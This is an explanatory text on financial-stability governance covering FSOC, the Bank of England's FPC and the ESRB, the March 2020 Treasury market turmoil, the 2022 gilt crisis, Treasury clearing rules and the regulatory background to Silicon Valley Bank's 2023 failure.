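A macroprudential authority is the public body that decides whether to use capital buffers, designations and mortgage limits. Few countries had one before the crisis. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, counted the committees in which central banks, regulators and finance ministries meet to discuss systemic risk. Of the 58 countries they studied, 12 had such a committee before the crisis and 47 had one by 2017.

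Besides meeting to discuss risk, a macroprudential authority needs a legal mandate that covers the whole financial system, because officials whose only duty is to protect depositors have little reason to look for risks elsewhere. It also needs data from firms that different agencies supervise, and the power to change rules or get others to change them. It has to be independent enough to act while a boom is still popular. And because its decisions cost people money, it should be accountable to someone those people elected. These last two requirements conflict, because an authority that needs a minister's approval is more accountable but less likely to restrain a boom.

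### Why authorities wait

Suppose a measure costs £1 billion a year in lost lending and cuts the yearly chance of a crisis from 4% to 2%. If a crisis would cost £100 billion, the measure saves £2 billion a year on average, so it is worth having. But for an official with a five-year term, the measure lowers the chance of a crisis during her term from about 18% to 10%, so it would prevent one in only about one term in eleven. Even then, nobody sees the crisis that didn't happen, while borrowers notice the lost lending every year. The official therefore has good reason to wait, and the tendency to do so is known as inaction bias.

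Lobbying also discourages regulators from acting. Agur and Sharma, economists at the IMF and George Washington University, compare macroprudential policy with setting interest rates. Inflation is easy to measure and a rate rise affects everyone, so no single industry has much reason to dispute the figures, while measures of systemic risk are open to dispute and macroprudential tightening usually falls on one rich, well-organised industry. They add that a central bank may put off acting because it knows it can lend to banks in an emergency.

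Lawmakers have tried several remedies. One is to publish an indicator, such as the suggested countercyclical buffer, so that an authority has to explain itself if it ignores the indicator. Another is to require the authority to report its decisions, including decisions to do nothing. A third is "comply or explain", which requires a regulator to follow a recommendation or explain publicly why it hasn't. The strongest is a power of direction, which lets the authority give a regulator a binding order. The last two help only when the authority wants to act and the regulator is reluctant.

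### The American council

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has ten voting members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). These are the Treasury secretary, the heads of eight federal agencies (including the Federal Reserve and the SEC), and an insurance expert whom the president appoints. Five others attend without a vote. The secretary sets the agenda in practice and can effectively veto many decisions, because they need the secretary's vote as well as a majority.

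Apart from designating firms, the council can do little more than recommend. After inviting public comments, it may ask an agency to adopt stricter rules, and the Dodd-Frank Act gives the agency 90 days to adopt them or explain in writing why not. The council can also ask Congress for new laws, but it has seldom done so, and Congress has not acted on any of these requests. Each year every member must state whether the government is taking all reasonable steps against systemic risk and, if not, what else it should do.

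The council had 36 staff in 2024. The Office of Financial Research, a separate Treasury unit with 162 staff, collects data for the council and can issue subpoenas to get it. Large banks pay for both bodies through a levy, so neither depends on Congress for its yearly budget. Both still depend on the Treasury secretary. The research office shrank under Steven Mnuchin, and its budget roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, mostly under Janet Yellen. The office has had no permanent director since 2022.

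### The British committee

Britain put its authority inside the central bank. The *Financial Services Act 2012* created the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), chaired by the governor of the Bank of England. It now has 12 voting members: six Bank executives, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets and the treatment of customers, and five outsiders. The chancellor appoints the outsiders for three years at a time and can't dismiss them over a policy disagreement. A Treasury official attends but has no vote, and the committee must by law disregard the official's view when deciding whether there is a consensus. If a vote is tied, the governor has the casting vote, so the Bank's executives can't be outvoted if they all attend and agree.

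The committee sets the countercyclical buffer. It can also direct the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, but only to use tools that the Treasury has listed. Except in an emergency, both Houses of Parliament must have approved those tools first. A direction must apply to a class of firms rather than a single firm. The committee can recommend almost anything else to the two regulators, which must comply or explain why they have not, and it must publish any explanation it receives. Other bodies do not have to reply to its recommendations.

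The law discourages inaction by requiring the Bank to publish, within six weeks of each meeting, a record of the committee's decisions, "including decisions to take no action", with a summary of the reasons. It also encourages inaction, because the committee must estimate, if it can, the costs and benefits of any direction or recommendation it gives the regulators, but not the cost of doing nothing.

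### The European board

*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* established the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes the regulation with its later amendments. The president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs the board, and the ECB provides its secretariat. The ECB has two of the board's 37 votes, and the 27 national central banks normally have one each. Nobody who works for a national government may be a member.

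The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations but not orders. It can address them to governments, regulators and EU institutions. Under the "comply or explain" rule, whoever receives a recommendation must report what it has done and "substantiate any inaction" to the European Parliament, among others. A warning needs only a simple majority, but a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes, so 13 members can block one. Publishing either also takes two-thirds, and the board must tell the EU's governments in advance so that they can react. Some warnings therefore stay secret, which protects banks from a panic but spares the government concerned the public embarrassment that gives comply or explain most of its force.

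The ESRB has more difficulty getting information than the FPC, which can draw on the Bank of England's own supervisors. It normally receives totals that don't identify individual firms. If it wants one bank's figures, it must give reasons, and the European supervisor it consults can send the request back and ask for better reasons. A 2025 amendment made it easier for the authorities to share data they already hold, and the ESRB must report on the remaining legal obstacles by November 2027.

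| | FSOC | FPC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Treasury secretary | Governor of the Bank of England | President of the ECB |
| Voting members | 10, mostly heads of agencies | 12, half of them Bank executives | 37, mostly central bankers |
| Finance ministry | Chairs, with a veto over many decisions | Attends without a vote and writes a yearly remit | No ministry officials among the members |
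| How it decides | Majority, or two-thirds for designations | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Majority, or two-thirds for recommendations |
| Binding powers | Designates firms and payment systems | Sets the countercyclical buffer and directs regulators in the use of approved tools | None |
| Soft powers | Recommendations to agencies and Congress | Recommendations to regulators and others | Warnings and recommendations |
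| Staff | Its own small office and a research office in the Treasury | The Bank's staff | A secretariat from the ECB |

### Money market funds

By the end of 2025, FSOC had used its formal power to recommend rules to an agency only once, over money market funds. These funds take cash from savers and companies and lend it for short periods to banks, firms and governments. They promised to buy back every share for $1, even if their assets had lost a little value. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and assets worth $99. If the owners of 50 shares leave with $1 each, the other 50 shares are backed by only $49, or 98 cents each, so everyone wants to leave first. In September 2008 one large fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer pay $1 a share, and investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds until the Treasury guaranteed them.

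Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, wanted money market funds either to let their share price move or to hold capital against losses. She gave up in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners opposed her. But an agency head who sits on FSOC can vote there without the approval of the agency's other commissioners. That November, with Schapiro's support, the council published draft recommendations similar to the ones her commission had refused to consider. The SEC then wrote its own rules under a new chair and adopted them in July 2014. The rules required funds that lent to banks and companies and served large investors to let their share price move.

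FSOC never had to issue its recommendations in final form, so the threat of an official confrontation seems to have been enough. But the Federal Reserve was also applying pressure, and the SEC still took almost six years after the run to adopt the rule. The method also needed a Treasury secretary who wanted the reform. SEC commissioners had some reason to resent it, since their chair could use the council to pursue what they had rejected at the SEC. In 2014 some of them complained that they could not even attend the council's meetings.

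### Directions that the FPC did not need

The FPC has mostly made recommendations rather than used its powers of direction. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) counts 24 recommendations since 2013. The FPC has directed the PRA on the leverage ratio, but by September 2024 it had never used its powers of direction over mortgages or over capital for particular kinds of lending. Even its limit on large mortgages is a recommendation, which the PRA turned into rules and the FCA into guidance. By September 2024 the committee had also never needed to vote.

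The regulators have little reason to refuse, because they help make the recommendations. The Bank's deputy governor for prudential regulation and the head of the FCA both sit on the FPC. FSOC's members also sit together, but each answers to a separate agency or commission, and there is no built-in way to end a dispute between them. After the gilt market crisis of 2022, the FPC recommended safer investment strategies for pension funds. It had to address this recommendation to The Pensions Regulator, which is not on the committee and had no legal duty to reply. The committee then asked for that regulator's remit to cover financial stability.

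The FPC could sometimes get others to act just by publishing a list of what they needed to do. Before Britain left the EU, it kept a public checklist of what governments and firms had to arrange so that customers would not lose access to financial services, and updated it as they made progress. The FPC could make few of these arrangements itself. But the danger had a known date and the gaps were easy to describe, and neither is usually true of a credit boom.

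### How governments answered the ESRB on housing

Housing is the clearest test of the ESRB's warnings. In November 2016 it published warnings to eight countries about rising house prices and household debt, and in 2019 followed up with recommendations to six countries. The responses varied. Luxembourg had no law allowing limits on mortgages relative to a home's value. It passed one in December 2019 and applied the limits from January 2021, more than four years after the warning.

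The Netherlands allowed buyers to borrow the full value of a home. The ESRB recommended a lower limit, but the Dutch government kept the limit at 100%, and the central bank instead made banks hold more capital against mortgages. Austria first relied on guidance that banks could ignore, then introduced binding limits in August 2022 after the ESRB recommended them. By then, higher interest rates were already ending the housing boom, and Austria let the limits lapse in 2025.

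The warnings probably helped officials who already wanted to act, but the IMF was often giving the same advice, so it is hard to say how much difference the ESRB made. The Dutch answer shows that "comply or explain" is weak when a government is willing to give its reasons and take the criticism. Such a government may even benefit from telling voters why they should be able to buy a home without a deposit.

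### Which committees raise the buffer

Edge and Liang tested whether the design of these bodies affects what they do. They rated a committee as strong if it had a basis in legislation, a chair, a way of voting, and either its own tools or a comply-or-explain power. Only 13 of the 47 committees were relatively strong. Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability* had earlier counted 41 committees, of which two could set policy themselves and 11 could issue comply-or-explain directives.

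Fourteen of the countries studied had set the countercyclical buffer above zero by May 2019. After allowing for credit growth and other conditions, countries with the strongest committees were about three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest, and they responded more to fast credit growth. Countries whose committee had four or more agencies were less likely to use it than countries where one agency was in charge.

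The probability that the buffer was used also depended on who set it. It was around 45–50% if the committee or the finance ministry set the buffer, or if the committee had a formal role in advising on it. That was three times as high as when the existing bank regulator set it, whether or not that regulator was part of the central bank. Edge and Liang suggest that a body with a new job has to build a new process for judging the whole economy, while a bank regulator keeps thinking about individual banks. They found no such effect on surcharges for systemically important banks, which fits this explanation because regulators mostly apply those surcharges by a set method.

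Britain and the United States match the pattern. The FPC sets the British buffer and has used it, while the Federal Reserve sets the American one and has never used it. But the sample is only 14 countries, and a severe crisis might lead a country both to create a strong committee and to raise its buffer. Edge and Liang controlled for how badly each country's banks had suffered, and the differences remained, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They did not try to judge whether raising the buffer was the right decision.

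The published version of their study, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), adds that credit growth made an increase in the buffer much more likely, but the credit-to-GDP gap had no significant effect. Authorities evidently used their own judgment, and the official guide did little to prompt them to act.

Some political scientists think many committees exist mainly for show, because governments had to be seen to respond to the crisis and a committee without powers was an easy way to do it. The large number of weak committees supports this view, though Edge and Liang think the few strong ones reflect a real wish to hand the work to experts.

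### Experts or elected politicians

The usual argument for leaving macroprudential decisions to independent experts is that the next election tends to come sooner than the next crisis. But these decisions also affect who can buy a home and which businesses get credit. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who sat on the FPC, proposed tests for delegating such decisions in *Unelected Power* (2018). Under his tests, lawmakers should delegate a decision to independent officials only if they can set a goal that outsiders can monitor and that the public broadly agrees on. Politicians must also have trouble keeping to the goal themselves, and experts must have good reason to think the tools work. The officials should not be making big choices about who gains and who loses.

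Interest-rate policy meets these tests fairly well, since an inflation target is easy to monitor. Macroprudential policy clearly meets the test about politicians' promises but does worse on the one about the goal, because nobody can directly observe how stable a financial system is. Its tools differ on the last test, since a capital buffer spreads a small cost widely, whereas Britain's limit on large mortgages particularly cut lending to people on low incomes.

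British law seems to allow for this by requiring Parliament's approval before the FPC can direct regulators to limit mortgages. Yet the committee recommended its mortgage limit in 2014, the year before Parliament granted that power. Because a recommendation needs no vote in Parliament, the tool with the clearest effect on who gains and who loses was introduced without one. Ministers could have objected and didn't, and the committee published its reasons, but this is weaker consent than the law requires for directions.

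Agur and Sharma note that giving the central bank sole charge of interest rates, bank supervision and macroprudential policy would end disputes between agencies, but would also create an unwieldy institution beyond democratic control. The central bank might also be slow to admit that a bank is in trouble, because a failure would damage its reputation as a supervisor and, in turn, its credibility on inflation. A committee of many agencies avoids these problems, but takes longer to agree and gives lobbyists more places to apply pressure. The Bank of England does all three jobs, but assigns them to separate committees with outside members to limit these risks.

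Under the American arrangement, voters can at least identify who is responsible, but policy changes with each administration. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of climate change, which the council has taken up and dropped again under the last three Treasury secretaries. The guidance on designation has been repeatedly revised and reversed in the same way. Edge and Liang found that countries where the finance ministry sets the buffer were more willing to use it than those that left it to a bank regulator. This does not settle the dispute, but it is evidence against the view that ministers always favour delay.

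### Growth enters the mandate

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has changed FSOC's priorities more openly than his predecessors did. He told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2026 that economic growth and economic security were essential to financial stability. In remarks reported by The Hawk, an Indian news site, he called economic stagnation "itself a threat to financial stability," arguing that growth strengthens the finances of households, businesses and banks and so makes defaults less likely. He also warned that a system with no risk would have the stability of a graveyard, and complained that the council used to describe nearly every major market as a vulnerability.

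Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress had created the council after the 2008 crash to protect families, and that the administration was weakening those protections and ignoring risks. She said private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks, "looks like a ticking time bomb".

Bessent's complaint about long lists of vulnerabilities is reasonable, because a council that worries about everything doesn't show its members what to do first. His argument about growth is weaker. Growth makes borrowers safer for a time, but the American economy was also growing in 2006, and Crockett warned that risk builds up in such years. The council's three purposes under the Dodd-Frank Act are to identify risks, promote market discipline and respond to threats. Growth is not among them, so the new emphasis on growth depends on the chair's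 view of what causes instability, and the next chair can drop it.

The council now has a working group on household resilience, which has some basis in economics, since heavily indebted households can deepen a recession even when banks are sound. At the meeting on 29 September 2026, according to Newsroom America, Treasury staff reported that household finances were broadly healthy and discussed what agencies were doing about fraud. Fraud seriously harms its victims, but it seems unlikely to stop the financial system from working. The council's budget for the coming year is $9.3 million, compared with about $11 million in 2024.

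Since the FPC was created, British law has required it to support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment, as long as this does not conflict with financial stability. The FPC also must not act in a way that it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. Bennett and colleagues argue that stability and growth are often compatible aims, since a crisis is very bad for growth. The aims conflict over measures that would reduce growth now to prevent a crisis that may never come.

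Each year the chancellor sends the committee a letter on how to interpret its duties. In March 2020 HM Treasury asked it to consider how its policies affected the government's economic objectives and to explain what it was contributing to them. The more recent request to look at how the mortgage limit could better support home ownership goes further, because it concerns a particular tool. The committee must reply in writing, and the Treasury must publish the reply. Bailey (2025), the Bank's governor, replied on the committee's behalf that December. The committee may refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons, so in Britain "comply or explain" also applies to what ministers ask of it.

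## The Treasury market turmoil of March 2020

The pandemic was the first severe test of the tools that governments had built since 2008. In most crises, investors sell shares and buy US government bonds (Treasuries) because they trust the American government to pay. They did so again in late February 2020. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which falls when the note's price rises, dropped from 1.92% at the end of 2019 to a record low of 0.55% on 9 March (Fleming, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Then investors started selling Treasuries as well. By 18 March the yield had risen to 1.20%, and the note had lost about 6% of its value in nine days, while share prices were also falling.

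### The rush for cash

Vissing-Jorgensen's *The Treasury market in spring 2020* (2021) attributes the jump in Treasury yields to sellers who urgently needed cash, and rules out fear of default or inflation as the main cause. The sellers chose Treasuries because these were normally the easiest assets to sell.

Many groups needed cash at once. Companies facing lockdowns expected to lose much of their revenue. Savers withdrew money from investment funds. Traders in derivatives faced margin calls, demands for more collateral when prices move sharply. Foreign holders sold almost $300 billion of Treasuries in March, net of purchases, according to the FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020). Central banks and other official institutions accounted for about a fifth of these net sales. Some of them probably wanted dollars to support their currencies or to supply local banks.

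Logan (2020) reported in *Treasury Market Liquidity and Early Lessons from the Pandemic Shock* that American mutual funds sold almost $200 billion of Treasuries in the first quarter, the most on record. Many of these funds let savers withdraw every day but own corporate bonds that are hard to sell in a panic, so they sold their Treasuries first. Some sold before they had to, in case withdrawals got worse.

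Money market funds ran into trouble for the second time in 12 years. In March, investors withdrew $125 billion from the funds that lend to banks and companies, about 11% of those funds' assets. Among these, the funds open to outside institutions lost about 30%. The SEC's 2014 reform may have made the withdrawals worse. It let a fund charge for withdrawals or suspend them once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, which gave investors a reason to leave before the fund reached that threshold. In 2023, the SEC removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions.

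### How the basis trade unravelled

Hedge funds sold for a different reason. A Treasury future is a contract to deliver a Treasury on a later date at a price fixed today. Futures often cost slightly more than the bonds, even after counting the cost of borrowing to hold the bonds until delivery. In the cash-futures basis trade, a fund buys the bond, sells the future and keeps the difference. Because the difference is tiny, the fund borrows almost all the money through repo.

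Suppose a fund buys a bond for $100. It borrows $98.50 against the bond, pays the other $1.50 itself and deposits $0.50 with the futures exchange. It expects to earn $0.10 by delivery in three months, a 5% return on the $2 of its own money. Then a rush for cash pushes the bond's price down by $0.50, while the price of the future rises by $0.50.

| Demand for cash | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loss on the future, payable at once | $0.50 |
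| Smaller repo loan, because the bond is worth less | $0.49 |
| Exchange doubles the deposit because prices are volatile | $0.50 |
| Total | $1.49 |

The fund needs new cash equal to three-quarters of its original stake. If it can hold the trade until delivery, it will still earn roughly its $0.10, as long as repo stays cheap. If it can't find the cash, it has to sell the bond and buy back the future, which widens the gap between the two prices and brings margin calls for other funds with the same trade. This is the endogenous risk that Danielsson and Shin described, in a market most people considered the safest in the world.

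The FSB estimated that funds unwound almost $90 billion of these trades in March. Tooze, in *Chartbook Newsletter # 5*, called the question of how much harm this did the most contentious part of the story. Logan, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, considered hedge funds an important contributor but not the only cause. The data are poor, and the estimates for different sellers overlap. Many hedge funds are registered offshore, so some of their sales also appear in the figure for foreign holders.

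### Dealers at their limits

Investors mostly sell Treasuries to dealers, many of which are owned by large banks. The dealers hold the bonds until they find a buyer. Customers' trades with dealers rose from about $400 billion of Treasuries a day in February to about $650 billion at the peak in mid-March. But dealers had entered March with large inventories, most customers wanted to sell, and volatile prices made every bond they held riskier. For older Treasuries, which trade less than the latest issue, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices rose to almost 30 times its normal size.

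The Federal Reserve first offered dealers loans. On 12 March it offered $500 billion of three-month repo and promised another $1 trillion for the next day, according to the New York Fed statement in Finadium's *Fed expands asset purchases by sector* (2020). The loans did not solve the problem, because a dealer that borrows against its bonds still owns them. On 15 March the Fed said it would buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage securities, and on 23 March it removed the limits and promised to buy "in the amounts needed". Daily purchases averaged $104 billion in late March and $18 billion in late April, according to Fleming and colleagues. By 10 June the Fed had bought about $1.6 trillion of Treasuries and $700 billion of mortgage securities.

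Vissing-Jorgensen found that Treasury yields fell when the Federal Reserve stepped up its purchases on 19 March, not when it announced them four days earlier. Corporate bond prices, by contrast, began to recover on 23 March, when the Federal Reserve said it would buy the bonds, although it made its first open-market purchases only on 12 May. A promise to buy can calm investors who fear that nobody else will, but it doesn't provide cash to a fund that owes it the next day.

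The rescue worked, but it may encourage funds to keep less cash if they expect the central bank to buy their Treasuries in the next panic. The FSB raised this concern and warned that the purchases had left the underlying weaknesses in place.

### Capital that banks kept, and capital they would not use

Banks came through March 2020 far better than they had in 2008. Few people doubted their solvency, so lenders kept dealing with them. Companies that could no longer borrow in the markets drew on existing credit lines, and American banks' business lending grew by nearly half a trillion dollars in about three weeks. Lei Li, Philip Strahan and Song Zhang found that banks' condition before the pandemic did not limit this lending. They credited strong capital, but also large inflows of deposits and help from the Federal Reserve.

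This is good evidence that more capital made banks safer, but it was not a full test. Governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes on a huge scale, so most of the loan losses that banks feared never happened. Large banks in the United States and the euro area ended 2020 with higher capital ratios than they started with.

Authorities that had a countercyclical buffer released it within days. The FPC estimated that cutting the British buffer rate from 1% to zero would free enough capital to support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times banks' net lending to businesses in 2019, but banks did not have to lend any of it. In the euro area the buffer averaged only about 0.1% of risk-weighted assets, so there was little to release. Özlem Dursun-de Neef and colleagues found that releases supported lending, particularly by banks with less capital.

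Supervisors also told banks that they could run down their remaining buffers, but the results were disappointing. José Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay at the Federal Reserve compared American banks that entered the pandemic close to their buffers with banks that had plenty of room. The first group cut lending commitments to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4% more each quarter, and were 4% more likely to end an existing relationship. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank found the same pattern in loans to European companies. Firms that depended on banks close to their buffers could not fully replace the credit, and employed fewer people as a result.

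Banks wanted to avoid the limits on dividends, and they feared, as Turner had in 2009, that a falling ratio would alarm investors. They also did not know how soon supervisors would want the capital rebuilt. The FSB's *Lessons learnt from the COVID-19 pandemic from a financial stability perspective* (2021) said only that the way buffers work might need more attention.

Some buffers are also impossible to use. Suppose a bank has 100 of assets but only 35 of risk-weighted assets, because it mostly makes mortgages. Its basic risk-weighted requirement is 6% of 35, or 2.1, and a buffer of 2.5% raises this to just under 3. But it must also meet a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, which requires capital of 3. If it used any of the buffer, it would break the leverage rule.

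When the authority cuts a buffer to zero, banks no longer have to meet it, so they avoid the limits on dividends. This strengthens the case for a positive neutral buffer rate, although the leverage rule can still constrain banks.

Neither kind of buffer could have stopped the selling of Treasuries. The shock came from a virus, and the sellers were mostly mutual funds, hedge funds and foreign institutions that bank capital rules didn't cover. Nonbank firms owned almost half of the world's financial assets by then, up from 42% in 2008. FSOC could in principle have designated a large fund, but no single fund was important enough to explain the turmoil.

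### Did the leverage ratio keep dealers from buying?

Banks had long complained that the supplementary leverage ratio (SLR), the American version of the post-crisis leverage ratio, made Treasuries expensive to own. Treasuries have a risk weight of zero but count in full towards the SLR. An enhanced version (eSLR) required the parent companies of the largest American banks to have capital of at least 5% of total exposure. If such a bank's dealer bought $100 billion of Treasuries with borrowed money, the group needed $5 billion of capital to support them.

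On 1 April 2020 the Federal Reserve temporarily exempted Treasuries and banks' deposits at the central bank from this calculation. It let the exemption expire on 31 March 2021.

There is evidence that the rule constrained dealers. Giovanni Favara, Sebastian Infante and Marcelo Rezende found that when borrowers suddenly drew on their credit lines, dealers at the banks whose balance sheets grew more became less active in the Treasury market. Darrell Duffie, Michael Fleming and colleagues found that volatility explains most of the changes in how easily Treasuries trade, but when dealers' balance sheets are nearly full, trading becomes much harder than volatility alone would predict. However, a full balance sheet may reflect a dealer's own risk limits as much as the leverage rule. Dealers told Logan that their internal procedures for complying with regulation had made them slow to react.

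Other evidence suggests that the leverage ratio did not cause the panic itself. Trading conditions improved markedly on 24 March, a week before the exemption began. Principal trading firms, which trade Treasuries electronically with their own money and are not subject to the leverage ratio, pulled back somewhat more than the dealers did. The market also did not seize up again when the exemption ended in 2021. The leverage ratio probably worsened the turmoil somewhat, but under any capital rule, dealers would have had good reason to hesitate before buying falling bonds when so many holders were selling at once.

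American regulators nevertheless loosened the eSLR in November 2025, effective by April 2026 at the latest. They kept Treasuries in the calculation but replaced the fixed 5% with 3% plus half of each bank's international G-SIB surcharge. JPMorgan's surcharge is 2.5%, so its requirement is 4.25%, and it must hold $4.25 billion of capital against $100 billion of Treasuries. The regulators estimated that the change would lower requirements by about $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the parent companies, but by more than $200 billion for their banking subsidiaries. Most of the capital freed in the subsidiaries must stay within the group, because the parents still have to meet their own requirements.

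Michael Barr opposed the change. He expected banks to pay out what they could to shareholders and use the rest for more profitable business than trading Treasuries. Another problem is that a permanently lower requirement gives dealers more room in calm markets. If they fill it with Treasuries, they will enter the next panic with full inventories, as they did in 2020. An exemption that regulators switch on in a crisis would avoid this, but they would have to act faster than they did in 2020.

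### British pension funds in 2022

The next panic in a major government bond market began on 23 September 2022, when the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on its 30-year bonds, known as gilts, rose by more than a percentage point within days.

Many pension schemes had invested in gilts through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed through repo to buy more gilts than the schemes could afford outright. Suppose an LDI fund holds long-dated gilts worth 100, bought with 75 of borrowed money. If yields rise by a percentage point, the gilts lose roughly a fifth of their value. The fund then holds gilts worth 80 and still owes 75, so its equity has fallen from 25 to 5. It must collect more money from the pension schemes or sell gilts into a falling market. Funds that served many small schemes could not collect the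 money fast enough, so they sold.

The schemes lacked cash, as the hedge funds had in 2020, and their sales drove prices down further. They were not becoming insolvent, and many were better funded than before, because higher yields reduce the present value of pensions due decades from now.

On 28 September the Bank of England said it would buy long-dated gilts for about two weeks. It bought £19.3 billion by 14 October, far less than the maximum it had announced, and had sold all of them by January. A short programme with a fixed end gave LDI funds time to raise money without suggesting that the Bank would always support gilt prices. The FPC had examined the risk from pension funds' borrowing in 2018, but yields rose further and faster than regulators and funds had prepared for. The FPC later recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

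### The tariff shock of April 2025

Treasuries came under strain again after President Trump announced high tariffs on 2 April 2025. The ten-year yield rose from about 4% to about 4.5% in the week to 11 April, while share prices swung sharply. Trading became more expensive, but the market kept working and the Federal Reserve did not have to buy bonds. Roberto Perli of the New York Fed reported that hedge funds had abandoned some bets on the gap between Treasury yields and interest-rate swap rates, but the much larger basis trade had remained stable.

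This was a milder test than March 2020. Treasury and futures prices stayed closer together, lenders kept renewing repo loans, and on 9 April Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The episode shows that a large basis trade can survive a sharp rise in yields, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if repo lenders also withdrew.

### Moving trades to clearing houses

In December 2023 the SEC adopted the main structural reform since 2020, a set of rules that will send far more Treasury trades through clearing houses. If a dealer buys $10 billion of a bond from one firm and sells $9 billion to another, it normally has to settle $19 billion of trades. If a clearing house takes the other side of both trades, the dealer settles only the $1 billion difference. Michael Fleming and Frank Keane estimated that clearing all purchases and sales would have cut dealers' settlement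 obligations by about 70% on the busiest days of March 2020.

However, clearing helps little when all of a dealer's customers are selling, because there are few offsetting trades to net and the dealer still ends up with the bonds. Clearing houses also require margin, which should limit hedge funds' borrowing in calm times, since many have been able to borrow the full value of their Treasuries in uncleared repo. But in a panic, margin calls add to the rush for cash, and in early 2020 some clearing houses more than doubled the initial margin they held.

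The rules require a clearing house's members to clear the Treasury trades they make with other dealers or on the platforms where dealers trade with one another, as the National Law Review's *To IDB or to ECN* explains, but a mutual fund's ordinary sale to a dealer can go uncleared. The requirement for repo is much broader, so it will cover the borrowing behind the basis trade. Trades with central banks are exempt.

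In February 2025 the SEC postponed both deadlines by a year, to 31 December 2026 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2027 for repo. Commissioner Mark Uyeda, who leads the work, said in September 2026 that the agency did not intend to postpone them again, according to Mondaq's *The Desk*. On 30 October the SEC (2026) exempted some repo between affiliated firms and some with foreign counterparties, within limits. In a September survey, just over half of responding firms had funded a project to prepare for repo clearing, up from 38% in 2025.

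## The 2018 loosening and the bank failures of 2023

None of the American banks that failed in spring 2023 was a G-SIB. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of their size a few years earlier, and officials still disagree about how much the looser rules contributed to the failures.

The Dodd-Frank Act had imposed stricter standards on bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $50 billion of assets. In May 2018, Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act with votes from both parties. The act raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to companies with at least $100 billion if it saw a reason to. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories, a policy known as tailoring. It put most of those with between $100 billion and $250 billion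 in the least strict category.

Supporters argued that the old $50 billion threshold caught ordinary lenders that posed no danger to the system. A bank with $60 billion of assets was about a fortieth the size of JPMorgan, yet it had to pay for stress tests and a living will. Daniel Tarullo, the governor who led the Federal Reserve's regulatory work after the crisis, had suggested a threshold of $100 billion, and Barney Frank, one of the Dodd-Frank Act's two namesakes, also thought $50 billion was too low. The case for raising it to $250 billion was weaker. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing. Lael Brainard voted against the 2019 rules because she thought they went further than the Act required.

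The Federal Reserve later worked out what the changes meant for one bank in the lightest category, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB).

| Requirement | Under the earlier rules | Under the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year, from 2020 | Every two years, from 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the bank itself | Twice a year | None |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | In full | None at first, then a reduced version from late 2023 |
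| Internal liquidity tests | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Deducted from capital | Left out, if the bank chose |
| Living will for the holding company | Yes | No |

### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invested in them. As start-ups raised more money, they deposited it at SVB, which tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank could not lend out the new deposits that quickly, so it bought long-dated bonds, mostly government-backed mortgage securities. These bonds were very unlikely to default, but their prices depended on interest rates.

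Suppose a bank takes 100 in deposits, on which it pays no interest, and buys a ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year. If market rates rise to 4%, the bond is worth about 80. The loss does not matter much if the depositors stay, because the bank keeps earning 1.5% and gets its 100 back when the bond matures. If they leave, the bank must either sell at 80 or replace the deposits with borrowing that costs more than the bond earns.

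The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 4.5% in the year to March 2023. SVB could have protected itself with hedges, contracts that pay out when rates rise, but it removed them in 2022 to protect short-term profits. One examiner recalled that the managers had thought rates were "peaking", according to McMurray in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* At the end of 2022 the bank had about $91 billion of bonds classed as held to maturity, and their market value was some $15 billion lower. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its equity, even though it was larger than the bank's $13.7 billion of CET1 capital.

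Meanwhile, start-ups were spending their cash and raising less, so deposits shrank. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The announcement alarmed its customers. Deposit insurance covered $250,000 per customer, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. The same few investors also advised many of the customers.

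Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from SVB on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. The two amounts together were about 85% of SVB's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it had too little collateral in place there. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

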